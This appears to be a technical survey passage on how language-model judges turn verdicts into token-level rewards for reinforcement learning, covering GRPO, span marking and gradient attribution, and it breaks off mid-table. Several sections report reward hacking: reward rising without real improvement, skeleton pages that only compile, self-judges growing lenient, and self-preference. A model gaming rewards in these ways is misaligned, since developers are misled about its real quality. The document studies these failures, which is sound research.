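# Language models as judges of their own tokens: how the rewards are made and why self-judgement is unreliable

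## Rewards, tokens and judges

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, an outside process scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can score answers to some tasks by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running a piece of code. No such program exists for most writing, so developers use human ratings, a network trained to imitate those ratings, or a language model prompted to evaluate the text. A language model used this way is a judge (the usual term in the literature is LLM-as-a-judge), and it can be the same model that wrote the answer.

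### Generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions, which here is the language model in training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit within an answer, sets out this token-level formulation. It makes changes of state easy to track because appending a token to a text yields exactly one new text, whereas a web page or a software tool can respond to an action in ways that the text alone does not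 determine.

Suppose the prompt asks where and when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889." If each word is one token, the model makes eight decisions. At the sixth, the state is the prompt plus "The Eiffel Tower opened in", and the action is "Rome", which is the only wrong word in the sentence.

A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. A response-level reward is one number for the whole answer, given after the last token, while a token-level reward is a separate number for each token.

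### From a reward to an update

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the standard training step from a few quantities. One is a token's return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. Language-model training normally leaves out the discount factor that reinforcement learning in other fields usually uses to shrink later rewards. With a response-level reward, every token in an answer has the same return, because the only reward comes at the end.

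A return means little by itself. A score of 0.6 is good news if the policy usually gets 0.3 on that prompt and bad news if it usually gets 0.9. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual result, and what remains is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its noise. The policy-gradient update is then, for each token:

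change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(token | state)

Here π is the policy's probability for the token, and the gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable in that state. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the other way, and its size sets how far. A judge that supplies the rewards influences the policy only through the advantage.

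Most work on judges uses one of two algorithms. One is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, the value function, to predict from each partial answer how much reward is still to come. PPO uses this prediction as the baseline, so tokens within one answer can have different advantages even when the reward is a single number. PPO also limits the size of each step. It compares a token's probability under the new weights with its probability at the time of sampling, and once the ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, there is no incentive to move it further. The value function is itself a large language model, so it takes up memory, and Lambert notes that there are no established best practices for training one.

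Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit on step size and drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group as its own baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers the Eiffel Tower prompt four times and a judge gives the answers rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, where the 0.2 is for the answer with "Rome". The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57.

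Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the rewards come from a judge. Had the four rewards been 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages would have been +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The difference of 0.04 between the highest and lowest rewards could easily be noise in the judge's output, yet it would have moved the policy about as much as the earlier difference of 0.7. Lambert describes this bias towards prompts whose rewards vary little, along with a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. However, Dr. GRPO gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two of the sampled answers succeed, and those rare successes may be the most useful to learn from.

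### One false word

GRPO assigns an advantage of −1.57 to all eight tokens of the "Rome" answer, so the update applies the same multiplier to "1889" as to "Rome". This makes "1889" less likely in that position even though the date is correct.

This can still work over many samples. "Eiffel" and "1889" appear in both good and bad answers, so the pushes on them roughly cancel, while "Rome" appears only in bad answers and is pushed down. But the cancellation takes many samples and gets noisier as answers get longer. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. A solution to a grade-school maths problem runs to about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and they all share a single reward given at the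 end. Working out which tokens deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

In "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889", a token-level reward can target the error directly, for instance by giving "Rome" −1 and every other token 0. The result still depends on how the trainer turns rewards into advantages. If the trainer uses returns, the −1 also counts against "The Eiffel Tower opened in", because those tokens come before the penalty, but not against the final "in 1889". This can be sensible, since a phrase that tends to lead to an error may deserve some of the blame. If the trainer instead uses each token's own reward as its advantage, the penalty applies only to "Rome".

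### How a verdict becomes a number

Judges normally evaluate a whole answer and output text or probabilities over text. Several methods turn this output into a reward, and they differ in how much of its information they keep.

The most familiar kind of judgement is a written score. The prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10, often after some written reasoning, and a program extracts the number. Such scores are coarse. If all four answers in a GRPO group get an 8, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. One remedy is to use the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) contrasts the common practice of taking the most likely score token, or a sampled one, with taking the mean over all the score tokens. If a judge puts probability 0.5 on "7", 0.3 on "8" and 0.2 on "4", the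 most likely token gives a score of 7, while the mean is 6.7 because it includes the chance of a 4. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) computes its judge's scores with the same weighted sum.

Another form is a single True/False or Yes/No token, which carries one bit. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) makes the reward more graded by splitting the prompt into a checklist. In the paper's example, the prompt is a request for a three-bullet list that names Paris and avoids the word "travel", and an answer that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. The method samples several Yes/No verdicts for each item and counts the item as passed if enough of them are Yes.

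The remaining form skips the sampling and reads off the probability of "Yes". Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define it as

p(YES) = (probability of all Yes tokens) / (probability of all Yes tokens + probability of all No tokens)

where the sums cover the different tokens that can express each verdict. They describe a sampled verdict as a one-bit degradation of this quantity, since it makes an answer at 0.51 look the same as one at 0.99. Their experiments also indicate that p(YES) itself leaves information behind. Three open models graded their own maths solutions, with no reinforcement learning involved, and a small classifier read the models' internal activations at the point of the verdict. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, ranking them by the classifier caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking them by p(YES). The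 classifier needs labelled answers to train on, however, and it lost accuracy on a different dataset.

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a close relative of p(YES) as a training reward:

reward = σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, τ controls how sharply the reward reacts, and rewards below a threshold become 0. With τ = 1, the reward equals the normalised probability of "Yes", so a judge that gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.20 yields 0.75. With τ = 0.5, the same judge yields 0.90. The reward takes one run of the judge and no written reasoning, so it needs little enough computation to use during training. "Single-token" refers only to the judge's side, since the policy still receives one reward for the whole response, at the end of its answer.

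Before training, Shen and colleagues checked how often such a reward ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one. They used the open model Qwen3-8B as judge on grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The Yes/No reward ranked 88% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.5% for a written 1–10 score under a fixed rubric and 86.5% for a written score with a reference solution in the prompt. They then trained a very small model (125 million parameters) on the Yes/No reward alone. It reached 33.1% on GSM8K, against 30.5% for training on checked answers. The comparison favours the judge, because the judged run could draw on some 385,000 unlabelled questions while the checked run had about 7,400 labelled ones. However, the reason to use a judge is that it makes unlabelled questions usable for training. Some runs without checked answers collapsed, with accuracy falling while the reward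 stayed high. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Mixing in checked answers stabilised the training.

### Whose verdict it is

Shen and colleagues used an external judge, meaning a different model from the policy. An external judge can still come from the same model family as the policy, as it did for the competition problems, where Qwen3.5-9B was the judge and Qwen3-0.6B was the policy.

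A live self-judge shares the policy's current weights, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. Dash and colleagues explain that training can therefore raise the reward by making the judge more permissive, even if the answers don't improve. With a fixed external judge, the policy can raise its reward only by producing text that the judge already scores highly.

A frozen self-judge is an unchanging copy of the policy, usually from before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a baseline. The copy receives the question, the evidence and one proposed answer, and outputs whether the answer is correct. The paper calls this baseline "Policy LLM-Judge" and adapts it from Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method in which the policy itself scores its answers, so readers can't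 tell from the name alone whether the judge is frozen. Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient during training, but it doesn't correct errors that the copy already accepts, and the policy can learn to produce more of them.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Self-judging assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Otherwise, the policy would have nothing to learn from the model's verdicts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is the quality of a model's answers after they are filtered or reweighted by a judge's scores, minus their original quality. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of those that pass its own filter are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero means the filter does no better than discarding answers at random.

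On maths benchmarks, the smallest models Song and colleagues tested, and also Llama-2 7B, had a positive gap under almost no form of verdict, although they solved a fair number of the problems. Under some forms of verdict, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. Written reasoning followed by a score gave a positive gap in every medium-sized and large model, but the probability of the token "Correct" failed to do so in some medium-sized ones, including Llama-3 8B. Shen and colleagues, however, used the Yes/No probability successfully. The results most likely differ because Song and colleagues had older base models grade their own answers, while Shen and colleagues had newer models grade a much weaker student.

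In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) separate three cases in which a model may judge answers better than it produces them. For problems such as puzzles and proofs, a solution can be quick to check but slow to find. In matters of taste, a model can prefer prose that it cannot write itself, though nobody can measure this cleanly. For facts, checking requires a choice between a couple of tokens, while answering requires the right sequence from the whole vocabulary. They tested the factual case by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and further training on unrelated facts harmed their ability to produce it more than their ability to confirm it. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both the old and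 the new, so a model judging itself in that state would reward an outdated answer.

In those experiments, however, the researchers supplied the false answers. A self-judge has the harder task of judging the policy's own mistakes, to which the model gave a fairly high probability when it generated them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this on several open and commercial models and found them not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at answering in the first place. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly reports that later models gained little on any task from verifying their own answers, and that judges from another model family often helped more. It attributes the difference to models favouring solutions that resemble their own reasoning. This is related to self-preference, in which a judge rates its own text higher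 than the quality warrants.

For a live self-judge, the gap also changes during training. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared how well models judged final answers and full chains of reasoning after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The models got better at judging final answers as their own answers improved, but they could get worse at judging reasoning. A live self-judge that has to locate the faulty step may therefore lose accuracy while the policy's answers improve.

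## Asking the judge to mark words, spans or lines

The most direct way to get a token-level reward from a judge is to ask it which parts of the answer are good or bad. The judge reads the prompt and the whole answer, often writes a short critique, and lists those parts in a fixed format. A program then finds the tokens each listed part covers and scores them, typically +1 for good and −1 for bad. The remaining tokens get 0.

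### From a quotation to a row of numbers

Suppose the prompt asks where and when the Eiffel Tower opened and whose company built it, and the policy again writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in Rome in 1889." A judge might write that the year is right, that the tower is in Paris, not Rome, and that the answer leaves out the builder. It lists "1889" as a good passage and "in Rome" as a bad one. The program finds "in Rome" at characters 25 to 31 and looks up which of the policy's tokens cover those characters. With one token per word, this gives the first row of numbers below. The second row is each token's return.

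| | The | Eiffel | Tower | opened | in | Rome | in | 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Return | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

"Rome" has a return of 0 because the credit for the correct date cancels the penalty. The baseline has to correct for this. If PPO's value function predicts a return of +1 after "The Eiffel Tower opened in", the advantage of "Rome" is −1, as it should be. If the value function is poor, accurate marks can still produce a poor update.

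Judges quote text because they have no reliable way to identify the policy's tokens. Models from different developers usually split text differently, so "Rome" may be one token for the judge and two for the policy. The split can vary even within one model. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives the example of "Hello.", which a model may receive as "Hello" and "." but generate as "Hel", "lo" and ".". Character positions don't depend on the split, so *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts each quotation to a character interval and then to the policy's tokens. Quoting also shortens the judge's output. On a question-answering dataset, marking spans took about 40 tokens per answer, compared with 273 for labelling every token. Some methods, including Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization (TPPO), do have the judge label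 every word.

Quotation is one of three ways of pointing to a passage that Semin and colleagues found in earlier work. A model can also copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant passages, or give each passage's numerical start and end positions. All three can fail. Models tend to correct typos and factual errors as they copy, so a quotation may not match the original, and the passage most likely to change is the faulty one that the judge was supposed to quote. Models are also bad at counting characters, so the positions can be wrong. A short quotation can be ambiguous: if the judge had marked only "in", the program could not have told which of the two occurrences was marked. In tests on four labelling tasks, tagging was the most robust, but it requires the judge to reproduce the entire answer, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. Semin and colleagues also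 built a decoder that restricts the model to quoting text that is in the input. This prevents miscopying but not ambiguity, and it requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

Outright mismatches between the judge's quotations and the answer can be rare. Wang and colleagues told their judge to quote exactly, and between 0.9% and 2.5% of its quotations, depending on the dataset, did not appear in the answer. The program discarded those.

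### One score for a whole span

The mark on "in Rome" penalises "in" as heavily as "Rome", although "in" is also the right way to begin "in Paris". In a longer span, most of the tokens may be correct. The penalty also depends on the span's length. If the trainer uses returns, a bad span of ten tokens lowers the return of every earlier token by 10, while a one-token error lowers it by 1, however serious it is. A policy that splits "Rome" into two tokens is penalised twice for the same mistake.

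Wang and colleagues tried varying the score within a span when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. One variant gave the full score to nouns and verbs and a fifth of it to other words. Another gave the first token the full score and reduced it steadily towards the end of the span. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, these variants reached 0.237 and 0.253, against 0.291 for a uniform score across the span. Labelling tokens separately did worst, at 0.196. About 70% of tokens received a label, many of them function words with no bearing on quality. A uniform score over a well-chosen span was therefore the best option tested, but neither weighting rule used any information about the error itself.

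The unit can also be much larger than a phrase. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, have an off-the-shelf external judge list the numbers of the incorrect steps in a maths solution, and every token in those steps gets the same penalty. To reduce noise, the judge writes several critiques, and a step counts as wrong only if all of them, or at least half, list it. The reward for a token is

reward = 2 × (answer score) − 1 × (token is in a wrong step)

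so a token in a faulty step of an otherwise successful solution gets +1 instead of +2. The answer score, which comes from a rule-based check, has the larger weight for a reason. When the step penalty was too high, the policy wrote longer solutions made of simple, correct steps, and its final answers got worse.

### One model as policy and critic

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, tested span marking both with a stronger external judge and with a single model in both roles. (The work appeared at the EMNLP conference that November as *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*.) They call the judge a critic. It receives a description of the task, a few worked examples and the policy's text, and it lists the passages that help or hurt. In the sentiment task, tokens in positive passages get +1 and tokens in negative ones −1. A separate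 scorer rates the whole text, and that number goes to the last token. The total is

reward = α₁ × (outcome score) + α₂ × (mark)

where α₁ is 1 and α₂ is smaller. PPO then trains on this sum without any change to the algorithm.

In the self-critique setting, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was both policy and critic. The critic's weights stayed fixed while the policy's changed, which makes it a frozen self-judge. Cao and colleagues used this setting on three tasks:

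- **Sentiment.** The policy continued the first 4 to 10 tokens of a film review and had to make the text positive. A small classifier trained on film reviews supplied the outcome score.
- **Detoxification.** The policy continued sentences taken from the web and had to avoid toxic language. The outcome score was 1 minus the toxicity rating from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier.
- **Summarisation.** The policy summarised Reddit posts, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences scored the summaries.

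On all three tasks, the learning curves rose faster with the critic's marks than with PPO on the outcome score alone. In the self-critique setting, only detoxification has final test figures. The test measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. The table compares this result with those for GPT-2 large, a much smaller policy, with GPT-3.5 as an external judge.

| Test | Policy | Critic | PPO alone | PPO with marks |
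|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation | Llama 2 7B | Frozen copy | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| Preference score of summaries | GPT-2 large | GPT-3.5 | 3.25 | 3.88 |

Llama 2 did far worse when Cao and colleagues simply gave it a definition of toxic language and an example and asked it to avoid such text. It wrote at least one toxic continuation for 30.9% of prompts. Llama 2 could apparently find toxic words in its own text more reliably than it could avoid writing them, and self-judging depends on this kind of gap. In the Llama 2 detoxification runs, the policy trained with marks also did better than plain PPO for the same total computation, including the extra computation used to run the critic.

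Learning did not improve when Cao and colleagues marked random tokens at about the rate the real critic used, so the position of the marks mattered. But their experiments don't show how much of the gain came from better placement and how much from a heavier penalty on toxicity. The main text gives α₂, the weight on the marks, as 0.5 for detoxification, while an appendix table gives 0.2. If each toxic token counts −1, two marked tokens at the first weight, or five at the second, change the reward by as much as the outcome score's entire range. A PPO run with a proportionally larger outcome score would help to separate the two explanations. In the same task, training on the marks alone, without the outcome score, beat PPO on that score, which also fits with the marks dominating the reward.

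These tasks suit a self-judge because sentiment and toxicity often lie in particular words, and a model can recognise an insult without solving a problem or knowing a fact. Perspective API supplied both the training score and the final score. Cao and colleagues point out that the policy's text will become harder for a fixed critic to evaluate as the policy improves. They suggest training the critic too, but that would remove a safeguard, since a frozen critic can't become more lenient.

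In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), the current policy judges its own answers. It breaks each answer into single factual statements, compares each statement with passages retrieved from reference documents, and labels it on a five-level scale from correct to wrong. Because the statements are often paraphrases that an exact search would miss, a program matches each one to the sentence it came from by finding the longest sequence of characters that the two share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The program puts the reward on the token where the statement ends, and PPO passes the credit or blame back to earlier tokens.

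With this method, the average share of correct statements across three test sets rose from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen2.5 7B, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Part of the gain came from answering less often. The Qwen policy responded to 59% of biography requests after training, down from 73%. The retrieved documents also make the judge's task easier, since it mostly has to compare two texts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a live self-judge would do with only its own knowledge.

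### Critique first, then marks

*Text2Grad* adds a written critique and a trained reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a one-paragraph critique, then quotes the passages that support the critique. For summaries, it may quote at most two good and two poor phrases. For code, the prompt also tells GPT-4o whether the program passed its tests and what error it produced. Wang and colleagues then train Llama 3.1 8B to write the same kind of critique and marks, and use it as the judge during reinforcement learning. Each token gets −1, 0 or +1, and about 30% of tokens get a nonzero value. The judge is external to the policy, though for summarisation and coding both started from the same Llama model.

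The method beat PPO with a response-level reward on each type of task. On summaries, ROUGE-L rose from 0.262 to 0.291. On four coding benchmarks, it solved an average of 66.1% of problems on the first try, against 62.5% for PPO and 61.1% for the original model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions, it scored 34.7 against 32.4 for PPO. Each training step took 9% to 11% longer than with PPO.

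The PPO baseline on the summarisation task learned from preference data rather than GPT-4o's critiques, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of finer rewards from the effect of different information. One further run, which used human feedback instead of GPT-4o's, suggests that finer rewards help in themselves. With the same mapping from spans to tokens, it reached a ROUGE-L of 0.286, most of the way from PPO's score to the full method's.

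GPT-4o's marks could help or harm training, depending on whether the prompt had it reason before marking. When it marked passages without reasoning first, the coding average was 59.2%, lower than before any training, and the AlpacaEval score also fell, to 28.6.

### Naming the worst lines of code

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, apply the idea to web pages written in React, a JavaScript library, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an external judge. The program numbers the lines before it sends the code to the judge, which avoids the counting problem. In a single response, the judge gives the page an overall score from 0 to 10 and names at most three harmful lines, each with an impact of −1, −2 or −3. The program divides the impacts by 10 and adds any penalties from the compiler and from a linter, a tool that checks code for common mistakes. It then spreads each penalty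 over nearby lines:

share of penalty = max(0, 1 − distance / 4)

If the judge gives line 12 an impact of −3, tokens on that line get −0.3, those on lines 11 and 13 get −0.225, those two lines away get −0.15, and those three lines away get −0.075. Spreading the penalty allows for the judge marking a line near the fault instead of the faulty line itself, but it also penalises nearby lines that may be fine.

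These local penalties join the reward for the whole page. Like GRPO, the method has no value function. It pools the tokens of all sampled answers to a prompt, weights the answers equally whatever their length, and computes

advantage = (token's reward − pool mean) / pool standard deviation

This setup uses each token's own reward rather than its return. A penalty on line 12 therefore reaches line 9 through the spread but does not directly affect line 1.

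Qwen2.5-3B reached an 80% compile rate for its pages up to 1.9 times faster with the new method than with GRPO, which used the same whole-page rewards but no line penalties. Claude Opus 4.6, shown only the prompt and screenshots, preferred the new method's pages to GRPO's in 62% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the stage of training. Most configurations were run only once, and Yang and colleagues describe the speed-ups as upper bounds.

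It is unclear how much the judge's line marks contributed. A compiler error puts −1 on a line, more than three times the judge's harshest mark, and the main speed result concerns compilation. When Yang and colleagues removed the judge, the policy learned to hack the reward by writing page skeletons that compiled about 74% of the time but displayed nothing. But this also removed the judge's overall score, which alone could have prevented the problem.

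Another experiment shows that line marks can harm training. Yang and colleagues added a version of the judge that looked at a screenshot and the source code together, scored the page and named the lines responsible. At full weight, the compile rate had fallen 23.6 percentage points from its peak by the end of training. It fell only 2 points when the judge first scored the screenshot without seeing the code, then named lines in a separate call.

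### What marks leave out

The judge's third comment in the Eiffel Tower example was that the answer did not name the builder. The token scores don't reflect this comment, because an omission has no token of its own. The most defensible place for the penalty is the token that ends the answer, since that is where the policy stopped too early, but this amounts to a response-level reward. Sometimes there is a reasonable substitute, as in a coding example from Wang and colleagues where the critique is about two missing checks and the mark falls on the loop that should have contained them. Prose often has no such place. If the judge marks only errors, the policy can also improve its reward by saying less, which is why Wen and colleagues give a separate reward for informative statements.

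A judge that reads the whole answer also has to decide how to treat mistakes that the policy later corrects. Suppose the answer continues, "Correction: it opened in Paris." If the judge still marks "Rome", training discourages the error but may also discourage writing down a guess and checking it, which is useful in long reasoning. If the judge leaves "Rome" unmarked, nothing discourages the false start. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that later text may repair a flagged error, and they limit the harm by giving the final outcome much more weight than the local marks.

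In Yang and colleagues' experiment on competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4 graded each step of a solution. Every step after the first wrong one received a step score of 0, so a successful correction earned no step-level credit. The share of problems solved on the first try was still 9.6%, against 6.6% for GRPO with a reward for the final answer only. Grading each step independently could have credited corrections, but it barely improved on the baseline. Yang and colleagues attribute this to noisier scores.

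Finally, the judge's explanation need not match its marks. The judge could correctly write that the tower is in Paris and then list "1889" as the bad passage. The program uses only the marks, so it would penalise the date. Wang and colleagues require every marked phrase to have support in the critique, yet their own illustration of the format breaks this rule. The critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is about rejection. Human annotators accepted 82% to 94% of the marks in samples from the three datasets, so such cases may be uncommon.

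Even a mark that fits the explanation may not identify the cause of a failure. *JuDi* (2026), a study of faster text generation, gave Qwen3-Max a maths problem, another model's wrong solution and the correct answer, and asked it to highlight the words that led to the error. A classifier trained on these highlights consistently did worse than one trained on labels from counterfactual rollouts, which test a token by changing it and letting the model finish the solution from there. Qwen3-Max had the advantages of being an external judge and having the correct answer, which a self-judge would usually lack.

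## Tracing a verdict back to tokens with gradients

A judge that lists good and bad passages can give a sound critique and still list the wrong words. Another method is to ask the judge only for a verdict, then use its weights to calculate how much each token of the answer affected that verdict. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen self-judge.

Each training prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious". The judge reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and outputs True or False. If the verdict is True, the answer receives the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, such as wordiness. Plain GRPO would add up these weights and give every token in the answer the same advantage. Grad2Reward instead divides each weight among the tokens.

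Only True verdicts lead to this division. An unmet criterion adds no reward, so an answer that leaves out the builder of the Eiffel Tower gets a lower reward than the other answers in its group. The method therefore doesn't have to find a token responsible for the omission.

### From verdict to token rewards

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. The gradient of the verdict with respect to an embedding is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the verdict's log-probability would change if the matching number in the embedding changed slightly. Software computes these rates by working backwards through the judge's layers from the verdict to the embeddings, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens.

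Zhang and colleagues turn the gradients into rewards in four steps:

gradient for token t: g_t = ∇ log p(verdict), with respect to the embedding e_t

attribution score: b_t = g_t · e_t

share: α_t = exp(b_t / τ) / sum of exp(b_k / τ) over all tokens k

token reward = α_t × reward for the criterion

The dot in the second step means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The third step is a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A low temperature τ concentrates the reward on the highest-scoring tokens.

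The score b_t estimates how much a token contributed to the verdict, compared with a blank. It relies on a first-order approximation, which treats the judge's log-probability as linear near the actual embeddings, so the change in log-probability is the gradient times the change in the embedding. Setting a token's embedding to zero subtracts all of it, which lowers the log-probability by about b_t. Blanking the tokens one at a time would require running the judge once per token, while the gradient method needs one backward pass for each criterion met.

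A linear estimate is reliable only for small changes, though, and blanking a token is a large one. The scores also shrink as the judge becomes more confident. If True and False are the only options, the gradient of log p(True) is proportional to 1 − p(True). A token that scores 2 when the judge gives True a probability of 50% would score only 0.04 at 99%, assuming the same effect on the log-odds. At a fixed temperature, the softmax therefore divides the reward more evenly among tokens when the judge is more confident. The softmax also makes every share positive, so a token that made True less likely still earns a small reward when the verdict is True.

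The judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, because the gradient would miss any influence the tokens had on the verdict through a critique's wording. But skipping the reasoning can make the judgements worse, as it did for GPT-4o's marks in *Text2Grad*.

### How well gradients track influence

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar gradient score against actual changes to the text. Their score traces the policy's own final answer to a maths problem, not a judge's verdict. For 500 solutions, they replaced a token with the policy's second choice, let the policy finish the solution, and checked whether a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. The gradient score identified more of the tokens that changed the result than entropy, a measure of the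 policy's uncertainty at each token. Masking each token and rerunning the model identified even more, but training this way took 4.2 times as much computation as plain GRPO, compared with 1.4 times for gradients. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the average benchmark score was 51.3 for GRPO, 53.2 with gradient weights and 53.7 with masking. Random weights gave 51.1, so unequal weighting alone does not explain the gains.

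*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports more mixed results on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Keeping the words with high gradient-times-embedding scores preserved the output better than keeping random words. Removing those words changed the output more than removing random words in only one of the two models, though it should have done so in both.

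### Why position matters

Suppose a four-token answer meets a criterion worth 1, its tokens have attribution scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the temperature is 1. Grad2Reward trains on returns rather than each token's own share.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of the reward | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Return | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

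The first and last tokens have the same attribution, but the first token's return is 12 times the last's. The paper does not discuss this effect, but it follows from the formulas. Suppose the group also contains a four-token answer that fails the criterion, so all its returns are 0. Grad2Reward takes the mean and standard deviation over all tokens in the group, which gives the successful answer's tokens advantages of +1.57, +1.38, +0.85 and −0.60. Each token of the failed answer gets −0.80. Training would therefore reduce the probability of the good answer's last token almost as strongly as it reduces the probabilities of the bad answer's tokens. Subtracting a single group mean cannot correct for this, though PPO's value function could.

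In a long answer, a token's return can depend much more on its position than on its attribution score. Suppose one token out of 500 has a score of 2 and the rest have 0. At a temperature of 1, that token gets 1.5% of the reward and each of the others gets 0.2%, so the return falls almost steadily from 1 at the first token to nearly 0 at the last, wherever the influential token is. At a temperature of 0.1, that token would get nearly all the reward. Zhang and colleagues do not report the temperature they used, or a run in which every token got an equal share of the reward, which would have separated the effect of position from that of attribution.

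### A frozen self-judge against larger judges

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded their final answers to 500 test questions per dataset against the rubrics. The table gives the results for the smallest policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which used a frozen copy of itself as the judge.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
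|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Gradient size only (L1 norm) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size only (L2 norm) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Grad2Reward beat plain GRPO on every dataset with all three policies, and did so again when a Mistral model graded the answers. On the two medical datasets, plain GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same performance. The saving in time is probably smaller, because the backward passes make each Grad2Reward step slower.

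The two middle rows come from an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes. In these variants, the attribution score is the size of the gradient, without the product with the embedding. The paper's ablation table compares them with a row labelled "Vanilla-GRPO", but that row contains the untrained model's scores from the main table, which makes the variants look like large improvements. Compared with the GRPO scores in the main table, each variant is better on two datasets and worse on the other two. The product with the embedding seems to matter on HealthBench, where it adds about 6 points over either variant, but not on ResearchQA. The variants also use returns, so position alone is unlikely to explain the HealthBench gain.

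Zhang and colleagues then kept the same small policy and replaced its frozen copy with larger external judges:

| Test | Frozen copy (1.5B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B |
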